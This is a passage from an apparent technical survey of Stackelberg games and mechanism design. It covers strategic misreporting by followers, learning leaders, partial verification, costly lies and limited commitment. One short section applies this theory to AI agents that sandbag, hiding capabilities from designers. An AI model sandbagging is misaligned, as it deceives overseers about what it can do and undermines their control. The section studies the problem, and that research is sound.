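where φ is a positive number that she chooses. With a very large φ she nearly always lists her favourite target, and with φ near zero she lists all the tied targets equally often.

An honest attacker loses nothing from the lottery, because he is indifferent between its targets, but an imitator may have to attack a target he does not want. In the game with types 3 and 1, a type 3 attacker who poses as type 1 now attacks each target half the time and gets 1 on average instead of 3/2. This is still more than the 3/4 he gets by being honest, so he keeps lying and the defender still gets −1/2. The lottery can also lower the defender's payoff when the attacker is honest. With φ = 1, an honest type 3 would attack B 38% of the time, and her payoff from him would fall from −0.25 to about −0.44.

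The heuristic's main advantage is that the leader can compute each entry when she needs it, because it depends only on the type she has just inferred. For 5,000 types and 500 targets, the computation took a fifth of a second.

### Experiments with and without a zero-sum type

Gan and colleagues compared the policies in random games, varying how close the attackers' payoffs were to the zero-sum case. A typical game had 100 attacker types, 50 targets and 10 guards, and they averaged each result over at least 50 runs.

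When all the types were random, naive trust was only slightly less efficient than the optimal policy. The heuristic did about as well, except when φ = 10. This agrees with the results for random games in the previous section, where the leader usually lost little by trusting reports.

The results changed when the researchers added a single zero-sum type to each list. Naive trust became much less efficient than the optimal policy, whose efficiency sometimes came close to 1, and the heuristic usually fell between the two. This happened because, by the theorem, the zero-sum type is the best disguise for every attacker, and a random list is unlikely to contain anything close to it. The first set of experiments shows only that an attacker gains little from lying when he has no good disguise, so the second set is the better guide for a defender who cannot rule out an attacker who simply wants to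 hurt her.

### When the follower can feign any payoffs

In games outside security, the follower's best lie need not make the game look zero-sum. Birmpas and colleagues work out what a follower can achieve in any finite Stackelberg game if he can pretend to have any payoffs he likes. Their answer again involves the leader's maximin payoff,

M = maxₓ minⱼ U(x, j).

A follower can get the leader to commit to x and expect response j if and only if U(x, j) ≥ M.

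The condition is necessary because the leader can always guarantee herself M. It might also be sufficient, because if the follower plays j against x and answers every other strategy with whatever hurts the leader most, no other strategy earns her more than M, so she is willing to choose x. However, there may be no payoffs that would produce these responses, and the leader might notice this. Most of the proof therefore constructs payoffs that lead her to choose x without any inconsistency.

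The follower can find his best lie by solving one linear program for each of his actions j. Each program chooses x to maximise his true payoff V(x, j; θ) subject to U(x, j) ≥ M. He then picks the best result. In the two-target game M is −1/2, so if he wants to attack A, the defender must guard it at least half the time. His best payoff is therefore 3/2, as before.

The follower's best lie can leave the leader with more than M. In the prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, M is −2, but the follower's best lie leads to mutual cooperation, where both players get −1.

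A lie may also leave the leader with several equally good commitments, and the follower cannot control which one she picks. This happens when an attacker claims to value targets A and B equally, because the defender does not mind which one he attacks. If he instead claims that A is worth 1.02 times as much as B, she has a unique best commitment, and his payoff falls only from 1.5 to about 1.485. Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can nearly always get this close to his best outcome. The exceptions are games where two of the leader's actions are tied as her best response to the same follower action.

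Chen and colleagues prove that in games with a longer sequence of moves, the maximin condition is still exact if the leader has to commit to definite actions. They also show that the condition is not sufficient if she can randomise at each move, because the follower's pretended responses must then make sense at every later point in the game. He can still compute his best lie quickly, and it gets him at least as much as when she cannot randomise.

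All these lies require the follower to know the leader's payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) shows that he can learn what he needs while she is learning about him. He reports various false payoffs, observes how her commitment changes, and from this reconstructs enough of her payoffs to compute his best lie.

A follower can manipulate a leader even if she never tries to infer his type. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader sees only her own rewards and gradually settles on the action that has rewarded her most. A follower who knows her rewards can choose a fixed response to each of her actions so that she settles on the one he prefers. If the follower in the opera example always goes to basketball, she gets no reward whenever she tries the opera, so she learns to choose basketball.

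Birmpas and colleagues leave open how a leader should respond to a follower who can feign any payoffs. They consider the best policy very difficult to compute.

### Lying only while the leader is learning

So far we have assumed that the follower keeps up his lie after the trials end. If he can drop it, he can gain more. In the two-target game, suppose he behaves during the trials as though A were worth only a hundredth as much as B. The defender then guards B 99% of the time. Once she has settled on this strategy, he attacks A and gets about 2.97 a round, almost twice what he could get from the best lie he had to keep up.

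He loses little by this disguise. While she searches for his switching point by halving, he gets very little from most of the trials, but in two of the first ten she leaves A so open that he can attack it without giving himself away. He gets about 7 in total over the ten trials, and an honest attacker would get at most about 9. In each later round he gains about 2.2 compared with being honest, so the first such round is enough to make up the loss. She can see that something is wrong as soon as he attacks A in that round, but by then he is already ahead.

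As in the poacher game, listing an attack on B does not bind an attacker who can stop pretending to be another type. To hold a type 3 attacker to his honest payoff of 3/4, the defender would have to guard A at least three quarters of the time whatever her trials showed about his type, so the trials would be of little use.

### Followers who discount the future

Another approach is to remove the follower's incentive to lie during the trials. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a follower who knows the leader's learning algorithm and discounts future payoffs. A payoff one round later is worth only γ times as much to him as the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. He may discount the future because he might leave the game early.

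The leader's remedy is to react slowly. Suppose that she ignores each response until D rounds have passed. Anything the follower does now can then affect only his payoffs from round D onwards. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all of those together are worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

to him today. He will not give up more than this to mislead her, so his response is always within that amount of his best one. To keep the amount below ε, it is enough to wait

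D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε) rounds, where T_γ = 1/(1 − γ),

rounded up to a whole number. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, she has to wait 70 rounds. If γ is 0.99, she has to wait 922.

The follower can still lie when lying barely lowers his payoff. The attacker's payoffs in the two-target game can be scaled so that A is worth 1 and B is worth 1/3. If the defender guards A with probability c, attacking the wrong target lowers his payoff by the difference between 1 − c and c/3. If he accepts a loss of at most ε = 0.01, he can lie only when c is within 0.0075 of his true switching point of 3/4. The defender can therefore trust his responses except in that range, where she needs an algorithm that tolerates false answers.

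For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues provide such an algorithm, called Clinch. They prove that, among strategies that waste no protection on targets the attacker would not choose, the best one for the defender also minimises the attacker's payoff. The defender can therefore search for that minimum, which is easier. She keeps a lower and an upper limit on the protection each target needs, and tries a strategy in the middle of the remaining range. If the attacker chooses a target, it needs at least roughly as much protection as she has just given it, so she raises its lower limit. With n targets, the number of trials grows roughly in proportion to n, whereas the best earlier method needed a number proportional to n³.

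A common measure of such algorithms is *regret*, the total payoff the leader loses over T rounds compared with playing her best commitment from the start. Clinch, run in batches to create the delay, has regret of at most about n(log T + T_γ), ignoring smaller factors. In a pricing problem with unknown demand, a similar method has regret of about √T + T_γ. In both cases, the leader's average loss per round tends to zero as T grows, and the follower's patience adds only a fixed amount to the regret.

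Delay works only if the follower is impatient, and the delay needed grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Gan and colleagues in effect assume a perfectly patient attacker, since they count only what happens after the trials, so delay would not help a defender against him. The leader must also be able to commit to reacting slowly, because she will often be tempted to use what she has just seen.

### Recent work on learning with several types

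In these models, the leader faces the same follower in every round. In two recent papers, the followers' types are instead drawn at random each round from a distribution the leader does not know. Both papers distinguish *type feedback*, where the leader sees the types after each round, from *action feedback*, where she sees only the followers' actions.

Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, consider a leader who faces n followers at once. She knows the payoffs of all K possible types but not how common each type is. If she has m actions, sees the types and the followers' types are independent of one another, her regret is about

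√(min{m, nK} · T),

ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better. With three leader actions and five types, the bound is about √(3T) whether there are ten followers or a thousand. If she sees only actions, her regret still grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, but the number multiplying it can be very large. With A actions for each follower, it is the smaller of √(nᵐ Kᵐ A²ᵐ m) and Kⁿ.

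Bollini and colleagues remove the assumption that the leader knows the types' payoffs. They prove that she then cannot learn from actions alone in any reasonable time. If each payoff takes b bits to write down, there are games with only a few actions and types in which her regret is at least proportional to 2^(2b) over a similar number of rounds. With 32-bit numbers, that is about 2^64. In these games, she earns something only if her strategy falls in one tiny region, and the followers' actions outside that region don't reveal where it is.

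With type feedback, their algorithm reduces the regret to about √T. In each stage, the leader estimates how common the types are, works out how the more common ones respond to different strategies, and discards the strategies that look clearly worse than the best. She then halves her margin of error and begins the next stage. If the number of leader actions is fixed, the regret stays manageable as the game gets larger.

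Both papers assume that every follower gives his true best response in every round. Personnat and colleagues state this explicitly and consider it reasonable for online platforms and security games, where followers maximise their immediate payoff. The assumption fits a platform whose users don't return, since they have no reason to mislead it, but it fits less well when the same poacher comes back every season. With type feedback, the bounds apply as stated if the leader learns the type from an independent source, such as an investigation after the attack. If the follower reports it himself, she needs to give him a reason to be honest.

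## When false reports are costly or impossible

A poacher who imitates another type has to attack targets he would not otherwise choose. The report itself has been free so far, and any follower could make any report. In practice, some lies take money or effort and others are impossible. A minor can buy a fake driving licence. A customer can pretend to have arrived later than he did, but not earlier.

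Under *partial verification*, some types cannot pose as some others. Under *reporting costs*, they can, but they incur a cost. Let c(a, b) be the cost to a follower of type a of posing as type b, with c(a, a) = 0. The usual proof of the revelation principle covers the case where every cost is zero. In partial verification, every cost is either zero or infinite. Kephart and Conitzer allow any costs from zero to infinity.

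### A crate of produce

In their introductory example, a buyer has to accept or reject a crate of produce. She wants to accept it if it is fresh or decent and reject it if it is rotten. Only the seller knows which it is, and acceptance is worth 20 to him in every case. The buyer can inspect the crate, but he can change its appearance with dyes and scents, at these costs:

| | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
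|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh crate** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Decent crate** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rotten crate** | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If the buyer accepts every crate that looks fresh or decent, a seller with a rotten crate spends 10 to make it look decent and comes out 10 ahead. If she accepts only crates that look fresh, a seller with a decent crate spends 10 to make it look fresh and also comes out 10 ahead. A seller with a rotten crate would have to spend 30 to gain 20, so he doesn't bother. The buyer then accepts exactly the crates she wants, although sellers of decent produce have to fake its appearance.

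No truthful rule achieves this without payments. For sellers of decent crates to leave them unaltered, the buyer must accept crates that look decent, but then sellers of rotten crates will make theirs look decent too.

The usual proof fails here because accepting sellers who honestly report decent produce also lowers the cost of acceptance for a seller with a rotten crate, from 30 to 10.

### The nested range condition

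Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the revelation principle survives partial verification. Let M(θ) be the set of types that a follower of type θ can report, including his own. Their *nested range condition* is that

if θ′ is in M(θ), then every type in M(θ′) is also in M(θ).

The condition is that if A can pose as B and B can pose as C, then A can pose as C. It holds for arrival times, because someone who can pretend to be an hour late can also pretend to be two hours late. It also holds when everyone can pose as everyone else.

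To see that the condition is sufficient, take any rule g that assigns an outcome to each report, and let r(θ) be the report type θ makes under g. As in the usual proof, the leader replaces g with f(θ) = g(r(θ)). Suppose a follower of type θ now considers posing as some type θ′ in M(θ).

1. The lie would get him g(r(θ′)).
2. Type θ′ was able to report r(θ′) under the old rule, so r(θ′) is in M(θ′).
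3. By the nested range condition, r(θ′) is also in M(θ), so type θ could have reported it too.
4. He chose r(θ) instead, so he does not prefer g(r(θ′)) to what he gets by being honest.

When the condition fails, truthful rules can do worse than rules that let some types misreport. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, explain why with a three-type example. Suppose a university wants to admit strong and average applicants but not weak ones. A weak applicant can pass for average and an average one for strong, but a weak one cannot pass for strong. If the university admits only applicants who look strong, average applicants exaggerate and get in, while weak ones are kept out. To admit average applicants who report honestly, it has to accept everyone who looks average, including weak applicants who exaggerate.

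Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the nested range condition may be too restrictive for economic applications, so they also study rules that lead some types to lie. They show that partial verification can allow otherwise impossible efficient trade between a buyer and a seller. Myerson's result that some worthwhile deals must fail relied on eager traders being able to pose as reluctant ones.

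### Replacing a lie with a fee

Payments can sometimes restore honesty. Suppose the buyer of the crate charges a fee of 10 to accept decent-looking produce and accepts fresh-looking produce for free. A seller with a decent crate pays her the 10 he would have spent on dye, so he is as well off as before. A seller with a rotten crate would pay 10 for dye and 10 for the fee to pass it off as decent, which uses up the 20 he would gain, so he has no reason to fake and every seller is honest.

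With slightly different payoffs, no fee works. Suppose acceptance is worth only 15 to the seller of a decent crate, who has other customers, and 28 to the seller of a rotten one, who has none. The buyer can still get what she wants by accepting only fresh-looking crates, since faking freshness costs the first seller 10 and would cost the second 30. But a fee on decent-looking crates would have to be at least 18 to deter the seller of a rotten crate and at most 15 to keep the seller of a decent one. Paying sellers to admit that their crates are rotten does not help either, because a decent crate can be made to look rotten for free, so its seller could claim the payment too.

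The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose type b used to pose as type x, and the leader now lets him be honest for a fee of c(b, x). Someone of type a who poses as b pays c(a, b) for the disguise and c(b, x) for the fee. Under the old rule he could have had the same outcome by posing as x, at a cost of c(a, x). He is no more tempted than before if

c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x).

This *triangle inequality* is the cost version of the nested range condition. The crate example violates it because making rotten produce look fresh costs 30, while making rotten produce look decent and making decent produce look fresh cost 10 each, or 20 in total.

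If the leader cannot use payments, she needs more. Type b's outcome used to require a report of x and now requires a report of b, so posing as b must cost type a at least as much as posing as x did. Kephart and Conitzer prove that the following conditions are exact, for all types a, b and x with a different from b:

| | Followers' payoffs may change | Followers' payoffs must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
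| **Payments may change** | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x), unless no chain of possible lies leads from b to a | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x) |
| **Payments must stay the same** | c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) whenever b can pose as x | every cost is zero or infinite, and the nested range condition holds |

If a condition fails, then for some outcomes and payoffs, a rule that leads followers to lie achieves something no truthful rule can. A truthful rule may still do as well in a particular case, as the fee of 10 did.

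The exception in the table matters when the leader can pay type a for his honesty without attracting type b. Kephart and Conitzer give the example of a city that stocks a food bank in each of four districts. A resident "lies" by travelling to another district's bank. The city wants people in the North to eat fibre and people in the West to eat protein, but northerners value protein at 9 and fibre at 1. Travelling to the West costs them 2, so if the city stocks protein there, they get 9 − 2 = 7 by going. The city can keep them at home by paying them 6 on top of their fibre. Nobody else can get to the North to collect this money, so everyone stays in their own district and the city reaches its maximum score of 40.

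If the city wants every resident to be equally well off, it cannot pay northerners so much, and its best truthful rule scores only 30. It can score 35 by instead stocking protein in the South and letting westerners travel there at a cost of 2. The same trip costs northerners 8, which is enough to deter them.

### A corrected theorem

When every cost is zero or infinite and the leader can use payments, the condition in the table reduces to *strong decomposability*. Vincenzo Auletta, Paolo Penna, Giuseppe Persiano and Carmine Ventre had claimed that, with payments, the revelation principle holds exactly when a reduced version of the problem satisfies the nested range condition. Lan Yu found a mistake and proved that strong decomposability, which is slightly weaker, is the correct condition. Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) accept the correction in *A response to “Mechanism Design with Partial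 Verification and Revelation Principle”* and note that it does not affect their other results.

Two types belong to the same group if each can reach the other through a chain of possible lies. Yu's condition, strong decomposability, requires all the types in a group to be able to report exactly the same types. In the university example, weak applicants can look average but average ones cannot look weak, so each type forms its own group. Strong decomposability therefore holds, although the nested range condition fails. The university can admit average applicants and still get truthful reports if it pays weak applicants at least the value of a place for reporting that they are weak. If average applicants could deliberately do badly, they would claim this money too. Average and weak applicants would then share a group, but weak applicants still could not look strong while average ones could,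 so the condition would fail.

### Whether the principle fails at all

Some economists think the revelation principle fails in these examples only because the theory defines an outcome too narrowly. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, returns to Green and Laffont's counterexample, which has the same structure as the university's problem. The principle fails there if an outcome is just a place or a rejection, so Strausz counts what the applicant shows as part of the outcome. The university can then promise a place to anyone who says he is average, on condition that he shows what a strong applicant would show. An average applicant can be honest about his type and still get in, but a weak applicant who claims to be average cannot meet the condition.

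In Strausz's model, every type can choose every combination of outcome and evidence, but a type that chooses evidence it does not have receives an extremely low payoff. Every type can then make every claim, so the usual proof of the revelation principle applies.

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, do the same for lies that are costly but possible, such as inflated test scores or false addresses on school applications. They treat submitting a score as an action, which puts the problem into Myerson's framework of honest reports and obedient actions. The leader can therefore limit herself to rules under which followers report their true types and submit the scores she requests, though she may request false ones. In the crate example, the seller would say that his produce is decent, and the buyer would tell him to make it look fresh and would then accept it.

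Whether the leader can insist on seeing a particular proof also matters. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) shows this with two types who can each prove who they are or prove nothing. The leader wants to give each type the outcome it likes less. For example, a music teacher might want a violinist to take piano lessons and a pianist to take violin lessons, while each would rather stick to his own instrument. If she can make pupils play, she asks each to name his instrument, has him play it, and teaches him the other. A violinist who wanted violin lessons would have to claim to be a pianist and then play the piano, which he cannot do.

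The teacher's plan fails if pupils may refuse to play, because she has to teach something to those who refuse. Whether she teaches them violin or piano, the pupils who play that instrument will refuse. She could solve this by responding to refusal in a way that both types dislike, such as giving no lessons. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that a leader who has such a punishment gains nothing from being able to forbid refusal, at least if her rule does not use lotteries. Fines can serve as the punishment whenever money can change hands.

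Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, assume that the leader cannot force the follower to show his evidence. In their example, an archaeologist who has found a rare coin can show it to a court or hide it, and the court cannot search every hiding place. They call evidence *normal* if each type has a single proof that establishes everything he could establish, as when he can hand over all his documents at once. The follower can then report his type and show his strongest proof. They show that without normality, the leader may need three stages, in which the follower reports his type, she asks for a particular proof, and he shows it or does not. Raymond Deneckere and Sergei Severinov reached similar results.

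The request in the middle stage may have to be random, as Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) explain in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*. Suppose a bar wants to give a dollar to pianists who can play both classical music and blues, but an audition leaves time for only one piece, which cannot prove both skills. The bar can ask anyone who claims both to play one style, chosen by coin toss, and fine him $10 if he cannot. A pianist who plays only blues would lose $4.50 on average by claiming both, so only those who can play both will claim it. If pianists knew in advance which style the bar would request, someone who could play only that style could claim both and collect the dollar.

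### Which proof to request

Kephart and Conitzer agree that a report followed by a request restores the principle "in a particular weak sense", but they think this is of little use to a designer. She knows that each type should report honestly and then show the appearance she requests, but she still has to work out which appearance to request from each type. There are 27 ways to do this with three types of crate and three appearances, and about 10²⁶ with twenty of each.

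If the evidence is normal, the leader can ask each type for his strongest proof. But this works less well when proof is costly. Kephart and Conitzer point out that a follower who had to produce all the evidence he could might prefer not to participate, or to pose as a type who can prove nothing.

Auletta and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether any rule, truthful or not, can give each type the outcome the leader wants for it. Zhang and colleagues later proved that finding the leader's best rule is NP-hard even if she only accepts or rejects and every follower wants to be accepted. It is therefore also hard to tell whether she loses anything in a particular case by insisting on honesty. Kephart and Conitzer proved that this question is coNP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also solve every NP-complete problem quickly. The leader can quickly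 check whether a truthful rule achieves what she wants, but if none does, she has to find out whether some other rule would.

These hardness results do not cover rules under which the leader hears a report and then draws her request at random. If she can enforce such requests, she can use a linear program like Myerson's, with requests in place of recommended actions. With twenty types, twenty appearances and two outcomes, she chooses 800 probabilities. The objection is therefore strongest against a leader who must choose one request for each type, or who cannot punish a follower for not producing what she requests. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider large fines like the bar's unnatural in many settings.

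### Computing a truthful classifier

A leader can also limit herself to the best truthful rule. She loses nothing by this if the nested range condition holds, but can lose a lot otherwise. Suppose the university has one strong, one average and one weak applicant, and gains 1 from admitting each of the first two but loses 1 from admitting the weak one. If it admits anyone who looks strong, it earns 2, because the average applicant can pose as strong but the weak one can't. A truthful rule that admits the strong applicant must also admit the average one, who could otherwise pose as strong, and therefore the weak one, who could otherwise pose as average. Truthful rules thus earn at most 1.

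Finding the best truthful rule is still hard if types want different things and the leader cannot use lotteries. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard with only three outcomes, even when the outcomes lie on a line and each type prefers outcomes closer to its favourite. With lotteries, the problem is again a linear program.

In many classification problems, all followers want the same outcome, such as a lower interest rate for borrowers or a place for applicants. Partial verification lets the leader separate such followers even without payments. A rule is truthful as long as each type gets an outcome at least as good as that of every type he could pose as.

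For this case, Zhang and colleagues give a fast algorithm that works even without lotteries. It builds a network with a chain of links for each type, one link for each outcome, ordered from worst to best. Each link's capacity is the leader's loss from giving that type that outcome. Cutting one link in every chain selects an outcome for every type. Links of infinite capacity connect the chains so that no cut with finite capacity gives a type a worse outcome than any type it could pose as. The cut between the two ends of the network with the smallest total capacity then gives the best truthful rule, and fast methods for finding it already exist. With 100 types and five outcomes, there are 5¹⁰⁰ possible rules, but the network has only about 500 points.

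Lotteries can still improve a truthful rule by an arbitrarily large amount. They never help if the leader's cost is convex in the followers' common utility, meaning that each additional unit of utility she gives a follower raises her cost by at least as much as the one before. This holds for a lender if each further cut in a borrower's rate hurts her more than the last.

### Abilities that a follower can hide but not fake

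*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies partial verification to AI agents whose preferences and capabilities the designer does not know. A capable agent can pretend to be less capable, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. The paper shows that this one-sided imitation yields a revelation principle.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the principle to agents who report and act repeatedly, and whose abilities and goals may change over time. The theorem assumes that if type A can imitate type B, and B can imitate type C, then A can imitate C. It also assumes that a type that can imitate another can send every message available to that other type. These assumptions serve the same purpose as the nested range condition, at the same step of the proof.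 They suit agents who can only hide abilities, because if A can pass for B by hiding one skill, and B can pass for C by hiding another, A can usually hide both. They would fail for systems that could each look only slightly more capable than they are, like the university's applicants.

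## Leaders who cannot commit and leaders who compete

So far the leader has kept to her rule whatever she learned from it, but in practice she may want to change it. If a factory team shows that it can make 120 parts a day, the manager is tempted to raise its target to 120, and a team that expects this will make only 100. Economists call it the *ratchet effect* when a follower hides his type because the leader would use it against him later. The defender who learned from trial attacks could avoid this problem by committing in advance to a response for each type, but here the leader can commit for only one period at a time.

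### Renting to the same buyer twice

Suppose a seller rents an item to the same buyer for two periods. With probability 0.6 the buyer is a high type, who values each period's use at 2. Otherwise the buyer is a low type, who values it at 1. Both the seller and the buyer count the second period half as much as the first.

A seller who can commit to both prices charges 2 each time. The high type rents twice, the low type never rents, and the seller earns 0.6 × 2 + ½ × 0.6 × 2 = 1.8. Charging 1 each time would earn her only 1.5.

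A seller who cannot commit sets the second price after seeing whether the buyer rented in the first period. Suppose she charges 2 in the first period and expects only the high type to accept. She will then assume that anyone who refuses is a low type and charge him 1 in the second. A high type will therefore refuse, because renting at 2 gains him nothing, while waiting to rent at 1 gains him ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5.

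To make him reveal himself, she needs a first price p that satisfies

(2 − p) + ½(2 − 2) ≥ 0 + ½(2 − 1).

The second term on the left is zero because a buyer who has shown that he is a high type will pay 2 from then on. The highest price that works is 1.5. A low type who rented at that price would lose 0.5 and then face a price of 2, so he refuses and later rents for 1. The seller earns

0.6 × 1.5 + ½(0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7.

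She could also charge 1 in the first period. Both types would rent, she would learn nothing, and she would charge 2 in the second period, for a total of 1 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.6. Her best total is therefore 1.7, and her inability to commit costs her 0.1.

With more periods, or more patience, she may be unable to separate the types at all. Suppose there are three periods, each counting 0.8 times as much as the one before. A high type who passes for a low type in the first period can rent for 1 in the other two, which is worth 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 to him. He will reveal himself only if the first price is at most 0.56, but at that price the low type rents too. Laffont and Tirole (1988) conclude that *pooling*, where different types behave alike, is very likely in ratchet situations.

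A long-term contract helps, even if the two sides can later agree to change it. The seller can offer all three periods for 3.44. The high type accepts because this leaves him 4.88 − 3.44 = 1.44, and the low type refuses because the three periods are worth only 2.44 to him. The contract protects the high type from later price rises. But the seller still cannot commit to keeping the price high for a buyer who refused, because she and a low type would both gain by agreeing on a lower one. In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), Hart and Tirole find that the best long-term contract under renegotiation is closely related to the outcome when a durable-good seller cannot commit to future prices.

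A leader who deals with many followers may also keep her word to protect her reputation. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024) study a leader who can commit to terms for only one period at a time and whose followers all see when she changes them. Once she breaks a promise, nobody reveals anything again. If everyone is patient enough, the followers either never reveal their types or all reveal them, one after another.

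### Where the revelation proof breaks

The two-period rental also shows which step of the usual proof fails. Suppose now that 90% of buyers are high types. The seller would earn 2.3 if she got them all to reveal themselves at a price of 1.5, but she earns more in another equilibrium, where she charges 2 in the first period and a high type rents with probability 8/9. Then 80% of all buyers rent, and the 20% who refuse are split equally between high and low types.

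A buyer who has refused is therefore equally likely to be either type. Charging him 2 earns as much on average as charging him 1, so the seller is willing to charge 2. A high type then gets 0 whether or not he rents in the first period, so he is willing to randomise. The seller earns 0.8 × 2 + ½ × 0.9 × 2 = 2.5, compared with 2.7 if she could commit.

To turn this into a truthful mechanism in the usual way, the seller would ask the buyer for his type and make his choice for him. If he said "high", she would rent to him with probability 8/9, and if he said "low", she would not rent to him. In the second period she would charge 2 in every case. But after an honest report of "low" she knows he will not pay 2, so she charges him 1. A high type who expects this will claim to be low and gain 0.5.

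The original proof of the revelation principle assumes that a message m leads to the outcome g(m) no matter which types send it. Without commitment, the leader's response to a message depends on which types she thinks sent it, so honest reporting changes her response by changing her beliefs.

### Followers who tell the truth some of the time

Part of the revelation principle still holds for a leader who cannot commit and has one follower. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Bester and Strausz, 2001) proves that she loses nothing by asking only for the follower's type, and that answering honestly is still one of his best strategies, though he may not always use it. In the rental example, the seller can ask "high or low?" and rent for 2 to anyone who says "high". The high type then answers honestly eight times in nine.

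The proof reduces the number of messages to the number of types. Suppose there are two types, the prior probability of the high type is 0.6, and an equilibrium uses three messages. Depending on which message the leader sees, she believes that the follower is a high type with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. These beliefs must average to 0.6, but the second and third messages are enough for that. If the follower sends the second message three quarters of the time and the third one quarter, the average is ¾ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.9 = 0.6.

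Dropping the first message in this way leaves each type's payoff unchanged, because a type who used several messages was indifferent between them. The leader's beliefs after the remaining messages are also unchanged, so she responds as before. Her expected payoff is linear in how often each message occurs, so at least one pair of messages gives her as high a payoff as all three did. She can then label the two messages "high" and "low".

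The argument considers only the leader and one follower, and it can fail when someone else has a stake in the decision. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) discusses a counterexample by Bester and Strausz. The leader picks a number, and she wants 0 if the first agent is type 1 and 2 if he is type 2. The two types are equally likely. Type 1 wants 0.5 and type 2 wants 1.5. A second agent, who has no private information, always wants 1. Each player loses the squared distance between the chosen number and the one they want, except the second agent, who loses ten times that.

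With three messages, the first agent can say "type 1", "type 2" or "no comment", and the leader responds with 0, 2 and 1 respectively. The response is half a unit from the first agent's ideal whether he names his type or declines to comment, so he can do each half the time. The leader then gets −0.5 on average and the second agent gets −5. With only two messages, the first agent either reveals his type fully, which gives the second agent −10, or reveals nothing, which gives the leader −1. Neither outcome gives both of them as much as they get with three messages.

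Evans and Reiche show that advance payments solve this problem when only one agent has private information. In the example, the second agent would pay the leader to accept an arrangement that reveals nothing. When two agents have private information, payments are not enough. In another of their examples, allowing one of the agents three messages brings the parties a total of 13/8, and allowing only two always brings less.

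### Hiding the report from the leader

Bester and Strausz's theorem also assumes that the leader sees the follower's report, but she may do better if she does not. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (2003), they let the follower report to a device that sends the leader a message, possibly at random. The leader commits to how the device works, but not to everything she will do after reading the message.

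They give the example of an employer who can commit to a wage but not to the speed y at which she makes the worker work. The worker is equally likely to be either of two types, whom we can call clumsy and skilled. The work is worth 10y − y² to her if he is clumsy and 10y − y²/4 if he is skilled. Working at speed y costs a clumsy worker y²/5 and a skilled one y²/6.

If the employer could commit to speeds, she would set 12 for the skilled type. But if she cannot commit and knows that a worker is skilled, she sets 20, and he will not admit his skill unless the wage makes up for that. Some doubt about his type restrains her. Her best payoff under each arrangement is:

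| Arrangement | Speed after "skilled" | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **She can commit to speeds** | 12 | 40.1 |
| **She sees a report that is always honest** | 20 | 26.25 |
| **She asks nothing** | 8, for everyone | 27.2 |
| **She sees a report that is sometimes false** | 10 | 27.5 |
| **A device garbles an honest report** | 13.3 | 28.7 |

In the fourth arrangement, a clumsy worker claims to be skilled half the time. He must therefore be indifferent between the two reports, and each gives him exactly 0. In the last arrangement, he always reports honestly, but the device turns "clumsy" into "skilled" about 20% of the time. He gains about 1 when it passes on his report correctly and loses about 4 when it does not, which averages to 0. He would never choose the losing message himself, so the employer could not have got this result by letting him randomise. (He must also be unable to quit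 once he learns which message the device has sent.)

### Reports in, beliefs out

The device in this example produces one of two messages, but in a long relationship it is less clear which messages a leader might need. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, prove that a leader with one follower needs only messages that state a belief about his type. In each period their mechanism works as follows:

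1. The follower privately reports his type to the mechanism.
2. The mechanism draws a belief b, with probabilities that depend on the report, and shows it to both sides.
3. It then draws the period's outcome, with probabilities that depend only on b.
4. In the next period, the leader chooses a new mechanism.

The follower always takes part and always reports honestly. The belief b must also be correct. If φ(b; θ) is the probability that the mechanism draws b after a report of θ, and μ is what the leader believed beforehand, then for every type θ

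b(θ) = μ(θ) φ(b; θ) / Σ_θ′ μ(θ′) φ(b; θ′).

This is Bayes' rule, which implies that the beliefs average to μ. In the rental example with 90% high types, the mechanism announces "certainly high" for 8/9 of the high types and "equally likely to be either" for everyone else. The first belief occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. The seller rents out the item for 2 after the first announcement and doesn't rent it out after the second. Every buyer can now be honest, because the seller never learns that a low type is low.

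This fixes the step that failed, because the leader knows exactly as much under the new mechanism as she did in the original equilibrium and so wants to take the same action next.

The rest of the proof must show that type reports and beliefs are enough. A follower who has used several mechanisms also remembers the messages he sent in each, and his behaviour may depend on them. But Doval and Skreta point out that the leader never saw those messages and that the messages do not affect anyone's payoffs. If the follower acts differently after different messages, he must be indifferent between the two ways of acting. They construct another strategy for him that ignores the old messages and gives the leader the same payoff.

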